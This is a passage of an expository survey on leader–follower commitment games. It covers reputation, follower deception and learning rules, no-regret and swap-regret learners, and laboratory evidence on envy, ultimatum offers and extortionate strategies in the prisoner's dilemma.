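| 3 | 64% | 3.73 | 1.91 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 44% | 4.13 | 1.31 | 1/11 |
| towards infinity | towards 33% | towards 4.33 | towards 1 | towards 0 |

The table assumes that the follower always cooperates. At a ratio of 1, the strategies include tit-for-tat, which repeats the follower's last action. As the ratio grows, the leader's rate of cooperation falls towards 1/3 and the payoffs approach those of the one-shot promise. The follower's incentive to cooperate also shrinks, and it vanishes in the limit. A leader who doubts that the follower will respond to tiny gains therefore has to choose a lower ratio.

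Press and Dyson compare the follower's position to that of the responder in an ultimatum game. The follower can refuse the unequal division by defecting, which hurts both players. Refusing makes sense only if the leader might then accept a less unequal division. Against a fixed program, it lowers the follower's payoff and brings no later gain.

The rule has to bind the leader, because against a follower who always cooperates he would get 5 per round by always defecting.

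### Reputation instead of commitment

Someone who deals with many people in turn may be able to make his behaviour believable through his record, without a contract or a program. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, show that a good record can give a patient player what a leader would get from his best pure commitment.

Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, illustrate this with a firm that chooses high or low effort while a customer chooses a customised or standard product. The firm's payoff is listed first.

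| | Customised | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

As in the quality game, the firm always gets 1 more from low effort, so the firm and the customer each get 1 when they choose simultaneously. If the firm could commit to high effort, it would get 2 and the customer would get 3.

Suppose the firm meets a new customer in each period, and each customer sees what the firm did before. At the start, customers believe there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the firm is the kind that always makes a high effort, and that otherwise it simply maximises its profit.

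A customer buys the standard product only if she thinks the chance of high effort is at most 1/2. If the firm then chooses high effort, customers using Bayes' rule at least double the probability they assign to its always doing so. A probability of 1/1000 can double at most nine times without passing 1. A firm that always chooses high effort therefore sells the standard product in at most nine periods, and gets a payoff of 2 in all the others.

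The firm's average payoff from this policy is at least 2*δ*⁹, where *δ* is the weight it gives to the next period relative to the current one. This minimum is about 1.83 if *δ* is 0.99 and 1.98 if *δ* is 0.999. The firm can always adopt this policy, so no Nash equilibrium gives it less. Customers only have to expect high effort in the current period, even if they never become sure that the firm is the committed kind.

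If customers also think the firm might be a type that randomises, the firm can get a higher payoff. Mailath and Samuelson show that a firm with a reputation for choosing high effort two thirds of the time can get a payoff close to 7/3. The customer's payoff is then 2 instead of 3.

### What reputation leaves the customers

The theorem guarantees the firm's payoff, but the firm may be able to earn as much without always exerting high effort. Li and Pei (2020), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, calculate how rarely a patient player can take the action he would commit to. For the firm, this is the lowest frequency of high effort at which customers still give best replies and the firm still averages its commitment payoff.

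In this game, the answer is one third. For two thirds of the time, the firm randomises evenly between high and low effort, customers buy the customised product, and the firm gets 2.5. For the remaining third, the firm chooses low effort, customers buy the standard product, and the firm gets 1. Its average payoff is 2, the same as it would get from constant high effort.

| | Firm's average | Customers' average |
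|---|---|---|
| No reputation, one-shot equilibrium | 1 | 1 |
| Reputation, best case for customers | 2 | 3 |
| Reputation, worst case for customers | 2 | 4/3 |

Li and Pei prove that some equilibria are arbitrarily close to the worst case and others to constant high effort. The customers' share of the surplus over the one-shot equilibrium can therefore be anything from a quarter to two thirds, while the firm does equally well in all of them.

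Pei (2022), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, finds a setting in which short memories serve customers better than long ones. Each customer sees only how often the seller made a low effort in the last *K* periods, not the order of those periods or how long the seller has been in business. Pei assumes that effort costs the seller less when customers trust him. The seller can then secure his commitment payoff however short customers' memories are, but customers are sure to get nearly their best possible payoff only if *K* is below a certain cutoff.

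If *K* is 100 and a customer sees one lapse in the record, she may conclude that the seller has about a 1% chance of lapsing today. She then still trusts him, and he can go on lapsing about once in 100 periods. If *K* is 2, one lapse suggests a chance of about 50%, and she may refuse to trust him. A longer record lets more customers see each lapse but gives each of them less reason to punish it.

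### When reputation fails

A reputation can also make a threat believable. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, describes a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors, each of whom decides whether to enter its market. Fighting an entrant costs the store more than accommodating one. If everyone knows that the store only maximises profit and the series has a known end, the store accommodates the last entrant, so it gains nothing by fighting the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier entrant. A small probability that the store always fights is enough to keep competitors out until near the end of a long series. Those who stay out get 0 instead of the profit they would have made by entering.

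The store can prove its toughness because anyone who tests the threat sees how it responds. A firm that chooses its effort after a customer decides whether to buy may not get this chance, because if she doesn't buy, nobody finds out how hard it would have worked. Mailath and Samuelson show that customers may then never buy, even if some firms would always make a high effort, and both sides get 0 when they could have had 1 each. Levine and Fudenberg therefore weaken their result for games in which the players do not move simultaneously.

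Later customers may get less than earlier ones. When customers see only imperfect signs of effort, such as whether a product breaks, they can't tell an occasional lapse from bad luck. A profit-maximising firm takes advantage of this, and Martin Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved in 2004 that under fairly general conditions it eventually loses its reputation. The firm still gets its guaranteed average because the early periods count most for it, but customers who arrive after the reputation has gone didn't benefit from those periods.

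The leader also needs enough time. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) examines relationships that the players' own actions can end early, as when a successful attack on a currency topples the central bank. If the relationship ends before the leader has convinced anyone, the guarantee can fail.

The argument's most important assumption is that followers care only about the current period. A follower who stays for the whole relationship also has to consider how the leader will treat her after she gives in. Wolitzky explains that if a leader keeps repeating the same action, she sees how he behaves while she resists, but she may still suspect that he would treat her badly once she stopped. She may also want to build her own reputation. In a repeated battle of the sexes, each player wants to be known for insisting on their favourite event, and Wolitzky expects something like a war of attrition,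 in which both hold out until one gives way.

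## What can a follower do to keep more of the surplus?

So far the follower has mostly taken the leader's commitment as given, but she can often influence it. To lead well, he has to know what she wants and be able to bind himself, and she has to see what he has committed to. If they meet repeatedly, he also has to predict how she will adapt. She can make each of these harder, even if she cares only about her own payoff and not about fairness.

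### Misstating her preferences

In Schelling's house sale, the buyer offers 11 because he knows that the seller will accept any price above 10. If she deceives him into thinking she needs more than 23, he offers 24, and she gains 14 of the surplus of 15 instead of 1.

The same trick works against a mixed commitment. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) describes a type of game in which the follower has a safe alternative, which here is worth 0.2 to her.

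| | Follower: accept | Follower: decline |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: Up** | 1, 0 | 0, 0.2 |
| **Leader: Down** | 0, 1 | 0, 0.2 |

Declining is worth 0.2 to the follower, so she accepts if the leader plays Down with probability at least 0.2. He therefore plays Up with probability 0.8, which gives him 0.8 and her 0.2. If she claims that declining is worth 0.9 to her and the leader believes her, he has to play Down with probability 0.9. She then accepts and gets 0.9, which leaves him 0.1. The joint payoff is 1 either way, so the lie moves 0.7 from him to her.

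Her reply does not reveal that she is pretending, because she prefers to accept this commitment anyway. If he tries other commitments, however, she has to decline some that she would like to accept in order to keep up the pretence. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies followers who always behave as if they had someone else's payoffs.

Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower can use a false report to bring about an outcome if and only if it gives the leader at least his security payoff. Roughly, she pretends that she would answer every other commitment with the reply that hurts him most. He then expects no more than his security payoff from any other commitment, so he settles for the outcome she wants. She can calculate the best report efficiently if she knows his payoffs.

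A leader who believes the follower is therefore sure only of his security payoff, which can be lower than his payoff in every Nash equilibrium. In that case he would have done better without the power to commit.

Sometimes lying gains the follower nothing. In the inspection game, the inspector can guarantee himself −6 by always inspecting. He would get less than that if he inspected any less often and the inspectee cheated, so no report of hers can lead to that outcome. The best she can do by lying is comply and get 0, which she gets anyway. In Conitzer's game, by contrast, a lie can raise her payoff from 0.5 to almost 1, the most she can get in that game.

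A follower can find the best lie even if she knows nothing about the leader's payoffs at first. In Chen, Deng and colleagues' *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023), she sends him a series of false reports and watches how he responds. For example, she can claim that one of her actions is always best for her. He then commits to his best action against it, so she learns what that action is. The number of reports and the computing time she needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

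This method works only if the leader takes every report at face value. Chen and colleagues imagine a customer who opens many accounts on a website, so the leader thinks each belongs to a different person. If the leader suspects lies, finding even an approximately optimal way to counter them is NP-hard in general.

*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) shows that a leader can still improve his payoff by learning from a follower's replies over time, even if she knows he is learning and replies strategically. A follower who fakes her replies gives up something now to get better commitments later. Chen and colleagues point to work in which a patient leader uses this tradeoff to get truthful replies from a less patient follower.

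### Not seeing the commitment

Kyle Bagwell argued in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) that even a slight chance that the follower misreads the commitment can eliminate the leader's advantage.

When the two firms produce the same good, the leader commits to an output of 1/2 and the follower replies with 1/4. Suppose instead that the follower is certain the leader will produce 1/2 but observes the leader's output with slight noise. The follower will then treat any other reading as an error and produce 1/4 regardless, so the leader would rather produce 3/8 than 1/2. The same reasoning rules out every pure-strategy outcome except the Nash equilibrium, where both firms produce 1/3 and the follower's payoff is 1/9 instead of 1/16.

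Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the leader can keep his advantage by randomising a little.

| | Follower: small output | Follower: medium output |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: large output** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader: medium output** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Without commitment, both players choose medium and get 4 each. If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader commits to large and gets 5, while the follower gets 2.

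If she misreads his choice 1% of the time, there is an equilibrium in which he chooses large 99% of the time. When she reads "medium", she is as likely to be right as wrong, so she is indifferent between her two replies. She then answers with medium output about 51% of the time, which is just enough to stop him from choosing medium more often. He gets 4.99 and she gets 2.01, almost the same as with perfect observation.

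The equilibrium in which both choose medium also survives, so noise can improve the follower's outcome but doesn't guarantee it. Van Damme and Hurkens argue that the players are more likely to settle on the equilibrium close to the leader's commitment.

A small cost of looking can protect the follower better. She will pay to see the leader's output only if she is unsure what it is. In the firms' game, one output is strictly best for the leader whatever the chance that she looks, so he has no reason to randomise. She can work out that output without looking, so she never pays, and his choice can't influence hers. Morgan and Várdy show in *The Fragility of Commitment* that in many standard games with such a cost, the payoffs are the same as if nobody could see the commitment. The leader's advantage returns if the players are not fully rational, for instance if they occasionally make mistakes.

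The leader also has to know that the follower isn't looking. If he wrongly believes she is, he produces 1/2. She produces 1/3, expecting him to do the same, and earns 1/18, less than the 1/16 she would have earned by looking.

When choices are strategic complements and each player benefits if the other chooses more, the follower wants to see the leader's commitment. In the price version of the firms' game, the leader's commitment to a price of 3/2 raises the follower's payoff from 1 to 25/16. If checking his price costs her something, both firms get the Nash payoff of 1, even though she would pay much more than that cost to keep him at 3/2. She does better if she can get him to publish his price, so that she sees it for free.

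The follower may also gain by seeing more than the leader would like. If the customer in the quality game can examine each item before she buys it, the provider no longer gains by mixing in low quality, and the customer's payoff rises from 1 to 2.

### Judging from a short record

Often the follower sees only a sample of the leader's past actions, not his probabilities or the action he has drawn. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, show that in most games that are not zero-sum, the mixed commitment that would be best for the leader if she knew his probabilities is then no longer best. He has to choose probabilities away from the point where she is indifferent between two replies, and the fewer actions she has seen, the further from that point they have to be.

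In the quality game, this helps the customer. Suppose she buys if at least half of the items in the provider's record were high quality.

| What she sees | His best share of high quality | Provider's payoff | Customer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 past items | 73% | 2.21 | 1.45 |
| 100 past items | 61% | 2.37 | 1.22 |
| the exact probability | 50% | 2.50 | 1.00 |

With a record of ten items, the buyer gains 0.45 over her Nash payoff, while the provider loses only 0.29 compared with exact observation. But she has to take the record at face value. If she worked out that he offers high quality 73% of the time, she would buy regardless of the record, and he could then lower the quality.

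Muthukumar and Sahai find that a leader can still get close to the payoff from his best commitment if the record is long enough, and that he gains little by trying to mislead the follower about his probabilities.

### Limiting what the leader can bind himself to

Many commitments only narrow the leader's options. In *The Limits of Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022) give the example of a fishing company whose rivals see how many boats it sends out. The number of boats limits how much the company can catch, but it can still catch less than the limit.

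A limit of this kind does not help the leader in the firms' quantity game, because he wants to commit to more than his Nash output of 1/3. If he caps his output at 1/3 or above, both firms still produce 1/3, and a lower cap only reduces his profit. The follower therefore keeps her Nash payoff of 1/9. If he could instead commit to producing at least 1/2, he would get the full benefit of leading and her payoff would fall back to 1/16.

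When firms compete on price, the follower's interest is reversed. If the leader can promise to charge at least 3/2, both firms earn higher profits, but promising a maximum price helps neither.

Bizzotto and colleagues study a leader who chooses a set of actions from a fixed list. The follower sees the chosen set, and then both players choose their actions simultaneously. If the sets divide the leader's range of actions into separate intervals, he gets at least his lowest Nash payoff and at most what full commitment would give him. When there is only one Nash equilibrium, he can guarantee the lower bound by picking the interval that contains his Nash action, because the players will then end up at that equilibrium.

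Other lists can leave him worse off than no commitment. One example has two firms whose unit costs fall as they produce more. The follower's payoffs here come from the same formula as the leader's.

| What the leader can commit to | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any exact output | 1 | 0 | 0.400 | 0 |
| either below 3/2, or 3/2 and above | 3/2 | 0 | 0.150 | 0 |
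| nothing | 5/11 | 5/11 | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| either between 1/8 and 1/3, or outside that range | 1/3 | 5/9 | 0.081 | 0.185 |

In the last row, the leader commits to the range and produces 1/3 because staying outside it could leave him with only about 0.024. If he stayed outside, the follower might expect him to produce only 1/8 and would then supply most of the market herself. Given her high output, 1/8 would be his best choice outside the range. This is one of two equilibria, and in the other both firms get their Nash payoffs.

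The follower can rarely set the leader's list of options herself, but a regulator or a contract might. Bizzotto and colleagues find that in a standard model of competing firms, partial commitment is best for consumers and total welfare. Even a list with only two intervals can do better than full commitment or no commitment.

### Choosing a learning rule

When the players meet many times, the follower may let a learning rule choose her actions, as sellers on online marketplaces do. The usual test of such a rule is its regret, which compares her total payoff with what the best single action would have earned against the leader's actual moves. If *x*ₜ is his action in round *t*, *y*ₜ is hers, and *u* is her payoff, then

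regret = max over *b* of Σ [*u*(*x*ₜ, *b*) − *u*(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ)].

Swap regret is a stricter test. It asks how much she would have gained by replacing each action with another wherever she used it, for instance by playing Middle every time she played Right:

swap regret = max over π of Σ [*u*(*x*ₜ, π(*y*ₜ)) − *u*(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ)],

where π assigns a replacement to each of her actions. A rule has no regret, or no swap regret, if the average per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the leader does.

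*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that a leader can get nearly his leadership payoff from any no-regret follower, provided that none of her actions is weakly dominated. The leadership payoff is what his best commitment would earn in a single round. He repeats a commitment very close to the best one until she learns the best response to it. Against some learners he can get more, as in this game adapted from the paper.

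| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader's best commitment gives him a payoff of 0. He wants to play Bottom and have the follower play Right, but if he plays Bottom more than half the time, she prefers Middle.

Suppose a leader and a follower play 1,000 rounds, and the follower always picks the action that would have earned her the most over the rounds so far. The leader plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the last 500.

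| Rounds | Leader | Follower | Leader's total | Follower's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 5 |
| 501–505 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −5 |
| 506–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 990 | 0 |

Over the first half, Middle would have lost the follower 500 points, and that loss counts against it in her choices until the end. The leader averages 0.99 per round. The follower's total is 0, and no single action would have earned her more, so she has no regret. But she would have earned 495 more if she had played Middle whenever she played Right, so her swap regret is almost half a point per round.

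The leader can exploit many popular learning rules in this way, because they also favour whichever action has done best over all past rounds. A follower with no swap regret judges Right only by the rounds in which she played it, so she soon notices that Middle would have been better. Deng and colleagues prove that the leader cannot average noticeably more than his leadership payoff against such a follower in the long run. The same is true against any no-regret follower if she has only two actions or if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total.

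The protection can be slow to take effect. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives an example in which the follower loses only a tiny amount ε each time she plays the action the leader wants. If ε is 0.01, an average swap regret of 0.005 is enough for the leader to average 0.5, even though his leadership payoff is 0.

### Does the safer rule leave the learner better off?

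Holding the leader to his leadership payoff does not necessarily raise the follower's payoff. In *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024) study an employer who pays a worker for each success. In one example, he offers generous pay for half the rounds and then nothing. Because hard work has served her well so far, the worker keeps at it for a while without pay. He averages 5/12, compared with 1/3 under the best fixed contract, and she ends up with about 0.

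However, they also prove that in some cases both sides gain when the worker uses the simpler rule. In a numerical example that fits their model, each success is worth 1 to the employer.

| Worker's effort | Chance of success | Cost to her |
|---|---|---|
| low | 40% | 0 |
| medium | 70% | 0.15 |
| high | 100% | 0.3375 |

If the worker has no swap regret, the employer can do no better than a fixed contract. The best fixed contract for the employer pays nothing. Under it, the worker makes a low effort, so the employer gets 0.4 per round and the worker gets 0.

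Suppose the worker favours whichever effort level has earned her the most so far. The employer pays just over 0.625 per success for the first 80% of the rounds, and she makes a high effort. He then stops paying, and she drops to medium effort for the rest. He averages 0.44 and she averages 0.20. She gets five sixths of the surplus over the fixed contract, because the chance to exploit her later makes it profitable for him to pay her well at first.

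So no rule is best against every leader. In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) show that if a rule has no swap regret, no other rule does at least as well for the learner against every leader and better against some. Several popular rules, including multiplicative weights, can be improved on in this way in some games. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) shows, for a broad class of games and a suitably extended definition of swap regret, that for every rule that leaves substantial swap regret, there is some leader against whom the learner would have done better without that regret.

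A follower who knows something about the leader's aims can do better than pick a standard rule. If she commits to a rule and the leader sees it, their roles reverse and he has to find the best reply. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider's *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) shows how to compute her best no-regret rule when she knows only the probabilities of the original leader's possible payoffs. Under this rule, she in effect proposes a pattern of play that suits her, and switches to a rule with no swap regret if he departs from it.

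Learning speed also affects how much a player gets. Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2026), in *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, simulated a battle of the sexes in which each player gets 1 at their favourite event and 0.1 at the other's. A player using multiplicative weights averaged 0.70 against 0.36 for an opponent with no swap regret. The opponent learned more slowly, so it had to adapt after the first player settled on their favourite event. After Xu and colleagues adjusted the learning rates to match, the averages were 0.53 and 0.55.

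Learning faster can also have the opposite effect. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), a decision-maker, such as a bank that scores loan applicants, can choose to lead or follow by changing how often it updates its rule. It leads if it updates rarely, because the applicants adapt to its rule, and follows if it updates often enough to adapt to them. Both sides can prefer that the applicants lead.

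The follower can also keep the leader uncertain about when the relationship will end. An employer loses the worker's effort if he stops paying too early, and gains little from stopping if he waits too long. Guruganesh and colleagues show that the employer's advantage over the best fixed contract shrinks as he becomes less certain of the number of rounds.

When there are several followers, a leader may be able to manipulate them even if each uses a good learning rule. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers sellers on a marketplace whose owner tries to profit from the way their algorithms learn. Even if every seller has no swap regret, the owner may gain by changing his strategy over time. The sellers could prevent this by sharing private random signals, but competitors may not trust each other enough, and regulators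 often restrict what they can share. Collina and colleagues construct rules that protect the sellers without such signals, as long as all of them follow the rules. The sellers have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, and Collina and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no rules that are fast to compute in all games can give the same protection.

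## Do people accept the share that theory leaves to followers?

The followers in the models above care only about their own payoffs, so they prefer a small gain to none. In laboratory experiments, however, human followers often give up money to leave a greedy leader with less, and leaders who expect this ask for less. This willingness to punish protects followers well in some games but hardly at all in others.

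### Leading with output

In *Stackelberg Beats Cournot* (2001), Steffen Huck, Wieland Müller and Hans-Theo Normann had 134 students play the quantity game. Each student ran a firm that could make a unit for 6 and sell it for 30 minus the two firms' total output. *Cournot or Stackelberg Competition?* (Hildenbrand, 2010) lists the theoretical predictions.

| | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
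|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous choice | 8 | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| Leader first | 12 | 6 | 72 | 36 |
| Collusion | 6 | 6 | 72 | 72 |

Each session lasted ten rounds. In some sessions the students met a random partner each round, and in others they kept the same one. With random partners, average outputs were close to the predicted 8 when both students chose simultaneously. When one student led, leaders mostly produced less than 12 and followers typically more than 6. Fixed pairs competed less in both kinds of market. Total output was still higher with a leader than without one, so total welfare, which includes the buyers' gains, was higher too.

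Huck and colleagues found that followers often punished leaders who produced a lot. Given followers' actual replies, leaders would have earned much more by producing less than 12.

The follower in this market can punish the leader at little cost to herself. If he produces 12 and she produces *d* units more than her best reply of 6, she loses *d*² in profit and he loses 12*d*. For example, if she produces 8, her profit falls from 36 to 32, while his falls from 72 to 48, well below the 64 he would have earned without leading.

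Huck and colleagues attribute this behaviour to an aversion to disadvantageous inequality, meaning that followers dislike earning less than the leader. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt put a number on this dislike in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). When the follower is behind, her utility is

her payoff − α × (leader's payoff − her payoff),

where α is her envy weight. If the leader produces 12, a follower with an envy weight of 1/2 does best by producing 8, and one with a weight of 1 by producing 9.

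Much less envy is enough to remove the leader's advantage. Suppose the follower doesn't mind being ahead and the leader knows her envy weight. If that weight is above 1/7, he does best by producing 8, which gives both firms their Nash profit of 64. The threshold is low because leading adds only 8 to his profit even against a selfish follower, so a small increase in her output cancels the gain.

The model fits the experiment only partly. According to Hildenbrand, the followers seemed to dislike being behind, but the leaders seemed to enjoy being ahead.

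Another explanation Hildenbrand suggests is that a follower who picks a slightly wrong output loses almost nothing and so has little reason to work out the right one. He points to an experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt (2001) with the traveller's dilemma, in which 50 students made claims between 180 and 300. About 80% chose the Nash claim of 180 when the penalty for the higher claim was 180, but about 80% chose 300 when the penalty was 5.

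People also make little use of the chance to lead. Fonseca, Huck and Normann (2005) gave one firm a unit cost of 6 and the other a unit cost of 8, and let each commit early or wait. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory predicts that the low-cost firm will lead. It led in 31% of rounds, and the high-cost firm led in 18%. Firms that committed early produced about their Nash output on average, whatever their costs. In a related experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2006), firms first announced when they would produce. With random partners, leaders produced more than the Nash output but less than theory predicts, and both leaders and followers earned less than firms that chose simultaneously. A follower who punishes a leader may discourage later leaders, but she lowers her own profit.

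### Leading with prices

When firms compete on price, the follower does better in theory, so she has no reason to envy the leader. Kübler and Müller (2001), in *Simultaneous and sequential price competition in heterogeneous duopoly markets*, tested this case using a design much like Huck and colleagues'. The experiment had 120 students and 15 rounds per session.

| Predicted | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
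| Simultaneous choice | 4 | 53 |
| Leader | 6 | 58 |
| Follower | 5 | 68 |

In theory, sequential choice raises the firms' combined profits by 20 over the Nash level, and the follower gets 15 of that, or three quarters. In the experiment, followers got nearly all of the gain, since they earned more than they would have under simultaneous choice and leaders did not. Leaders charged more than firms in the simultaneous market, as predicted, but followers on average did not.

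The price results were much closer to theory than the quantity results. With random partners, median prices in the last five rounds matched the predictions. Hildenbrand finds this surprising, because choosing a price should take about as much effort as choosing an output, and the students had no stronger incentive to get it right. Carelessness alone therefore does not explain why followers depart from their best replies when they choose quantities but not when they choose prices. Envy explains the difference, because only the quantity follower earns less than the leader.

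The followers in *Endogenous Price Leadership with Asymmetric Costs* behaved similarly. When partners changed, high-cost followers charged 18.25 on average, close to the predicted 18, and low-cost followers charged 15.51 instead of 16. Leaders deviated more from theory. High-cost leaders charged 18.19 on average instead of the predicted 20, so their followers gained only part of the predicted benefit.

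A price follower's advantage also depends on what the players know. Nese, O'Higgins and Sbriglia (2023), in *Reciprocity and Learning Effects in Price Competition*, put 80 people with training in economics into fixed pairs for ten periods. When participants saw only the profits in their own market, prices were well below the predicted level and followers had no advantage. When they also saw the prices in their own market, followers gained an advantage in only a few markets. When they could look up past prices in every market, either followers had an advantage or the firms colluded in almost every market. Nese and colleagues argue that people who see only their own market tend to respond to low prices with low prices of their own, while those who see other markets learn that higher prices are more profitable.

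### Refusing an offer

In theory, the proposer in an ultimatum game offers at most 1 dollar out of 100. In *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (2004), Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the money on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. Responders rejected offers more often when the share offered was low and less often when the total sum was large.

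Fehr and Schmidt's model shows how envy protects the responder. If the proposer offers her a share *s* and keeps 1 − *s*, he is ahead by 1 − 2*s*. Accepting is worth *s* − α(1 − 2*s*) to her and refusing is worth 0, so she accepts if

*s* ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

A responder with an envy weight of 1 rejects any share below 1/3, so a proposer who knows this has to offer a third. Her threat to refuse is credible because she would rather have nothing than accept less.

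But at exactly one third, her envy offsets the money, so she values the deal no more than refusing. The proposer still leaves her with only what her next-best reply would give her, as a leader does when he mixes his actions. Her envy therefore raises her income without making her better off by her own standards.

A proposer usually doesn't know whom he is facing. Fehr and Schmidt suggest a rough distribution of envy weights, based partly on ultimatum experiments. The last column shows what a selfish proposer can expect to keep if he offers the share in that row.

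| Envy weight | Share of people | Smallest share they accept | Proposer's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 30% | 1/4 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 30% | 1/3 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 10% | 4/9 | 0.56 |

The proposer does best by offering a third of the total, which nine people in ten accept. Selfish responders would accept less, but they also get a third because the proposer can't tell them from envious ones. They gain the same advantage that a follower can get by misstating her preferences, without having to lie.

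Many proposers offer more than a third, and some of them may be generous rather than afraid of rejection. Fehr and Schmidt include a second weight for the discomfort of being ahead. Each dollar a proposer gives away costs him one dollar and reduces his lead by two, so if this weight is above 1/2, he prefers an equal split even when he could safely keep more.

The dictator game separates generosity from fear of rejection, because the other player has to accept whatever she is given. If fear of rejection were the only motive, dictators would give nothing. Christoph Engel's *Dictator Games: A Meta Study* (2011) found that they give 28% on average, so generosity is also a motive. But they give less than the 40% that ultimatum proposers offer, and more than a third of them give nothing. A follower who can't refuse therefore depends on how generous the leader is.

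### Playing against an extortionate program

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched 60 biology students with four programs. Each program followed a rule that fixed a linear relation between the two players' payoffs, and this rule determined how generous the program was. The payoffs had the same proportions as in the prisoner's dilemma discussed earlier, with 10 cents for mutual defection and 30 cents for mutual cooperation. The game lasted 60 rounds, but the students did not know its length or that they were playing against a program.

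The strongly extortionate program gained three times as much as the student, relative to the payoff from mutual defection, and the mildly extortionate one gained one and a half times as much. With the two generous programs, the baseline was the payoff from mutual cooperation. When payoffs fell short of it, the program's loss was three times the student's in the strong version and one and a half times in the mild one.

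A student could earn the most against each of the four programs by always cooperating. The last column shows what each program would then have earned.

| Program | Earned per round (cents) | If the student always cooperated (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 19.2 | 37.3 |
| Mildly extortionate | 20.8 | 33.1 |
| Mildly generous | 23.5 | 30.0 |
| Strongly generous | 23.7 | 30.0 |

The extortionate programs beat the students they played, as theory predicts, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortion and 67.7% against generosity. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated, compared with one in thirty of those facing generosity.

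Students who faced the strongly extortionate program earned about 12.8 cents per round, excluding their participation fee. That gave them 23% of the joint surplus over mutual defection, close to the 25% that the program's rule implies. But the surplus was only about a third of what it would have been if the students had always cooperated.

A student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often against the strongly extortionate program lost 1.1 cents per round and cost the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret such refusals to cooperate as costly punishment, and more than half of the students said that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. A student who maximised her earnings got an equal outcome against a generous program but had to accept the most unequal outcome against an extortionate one. Hilbe and colleagues doubt that the students simply lacked time to learn,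 because the generous programs were just as complex and offered similar incentives to cooperate.

Much of the difference could also come from simple reciprocation, since a follower who answers defection with defection can resist extortion without noticing it. Overall, the students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. In a long game, someone who kept to these two rates against every program would cooperate in about 37% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 63% against the generous ones. This difference is about three quarters of the gap in the experiment.

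### When people give in

People give in more often when they know they are facing a program and have time to learn how it behaves. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students and the two strong programs. They varied the number of rounds and whether they told the students that the opponent was a fixed computer program.

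| | Students knew it was a program | Students did not know |
|---|---|---|
| **500 rounds** | extortion earned 30% more | generosity earned more |
| **60 rounds** | no significant difference | generosity earned more |

In the long game with informed students, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous one 2.26, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. The students cooperated about equally often with both, in 68% and 65% of rounds respectively. Their cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. Over the last 60 rounds, that program averaged 3.13, more than constant mutual cooperation would have given it but well below its maximum of 3.73.

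The students who gave in earned more than they would have by resisting, but much less than those who met a generous program. The ratios that the programs enforce imply that students averaged about 1.65 points against extortion and 2.75 against generosity.

Students who did not know they were playing a program cooperated less with the extortionate program over the 500 rounds, so time alone did not make people give in. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. Alternatively, people may stop resisting a fixed program because they realise they cannot change how it plays. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would treat a human with a fixed strategy the same way. Some of the informed students never became more cooperative, even in the long game.

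Extortion can also work between people if one of them has more power. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* describes groups in which one player could replace a partner. In 13 of 29 groups, that player became an extortioner, cooperating in 37% of rounds while the partners cooperated in 59%. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents per round, compared with 22.1 for powerful players who did not extort. Their partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. Some of this difference may arise because the experimenters classified players by how they had played, so a player whose partners happened to be submissive was more likely to count as an extortioner.

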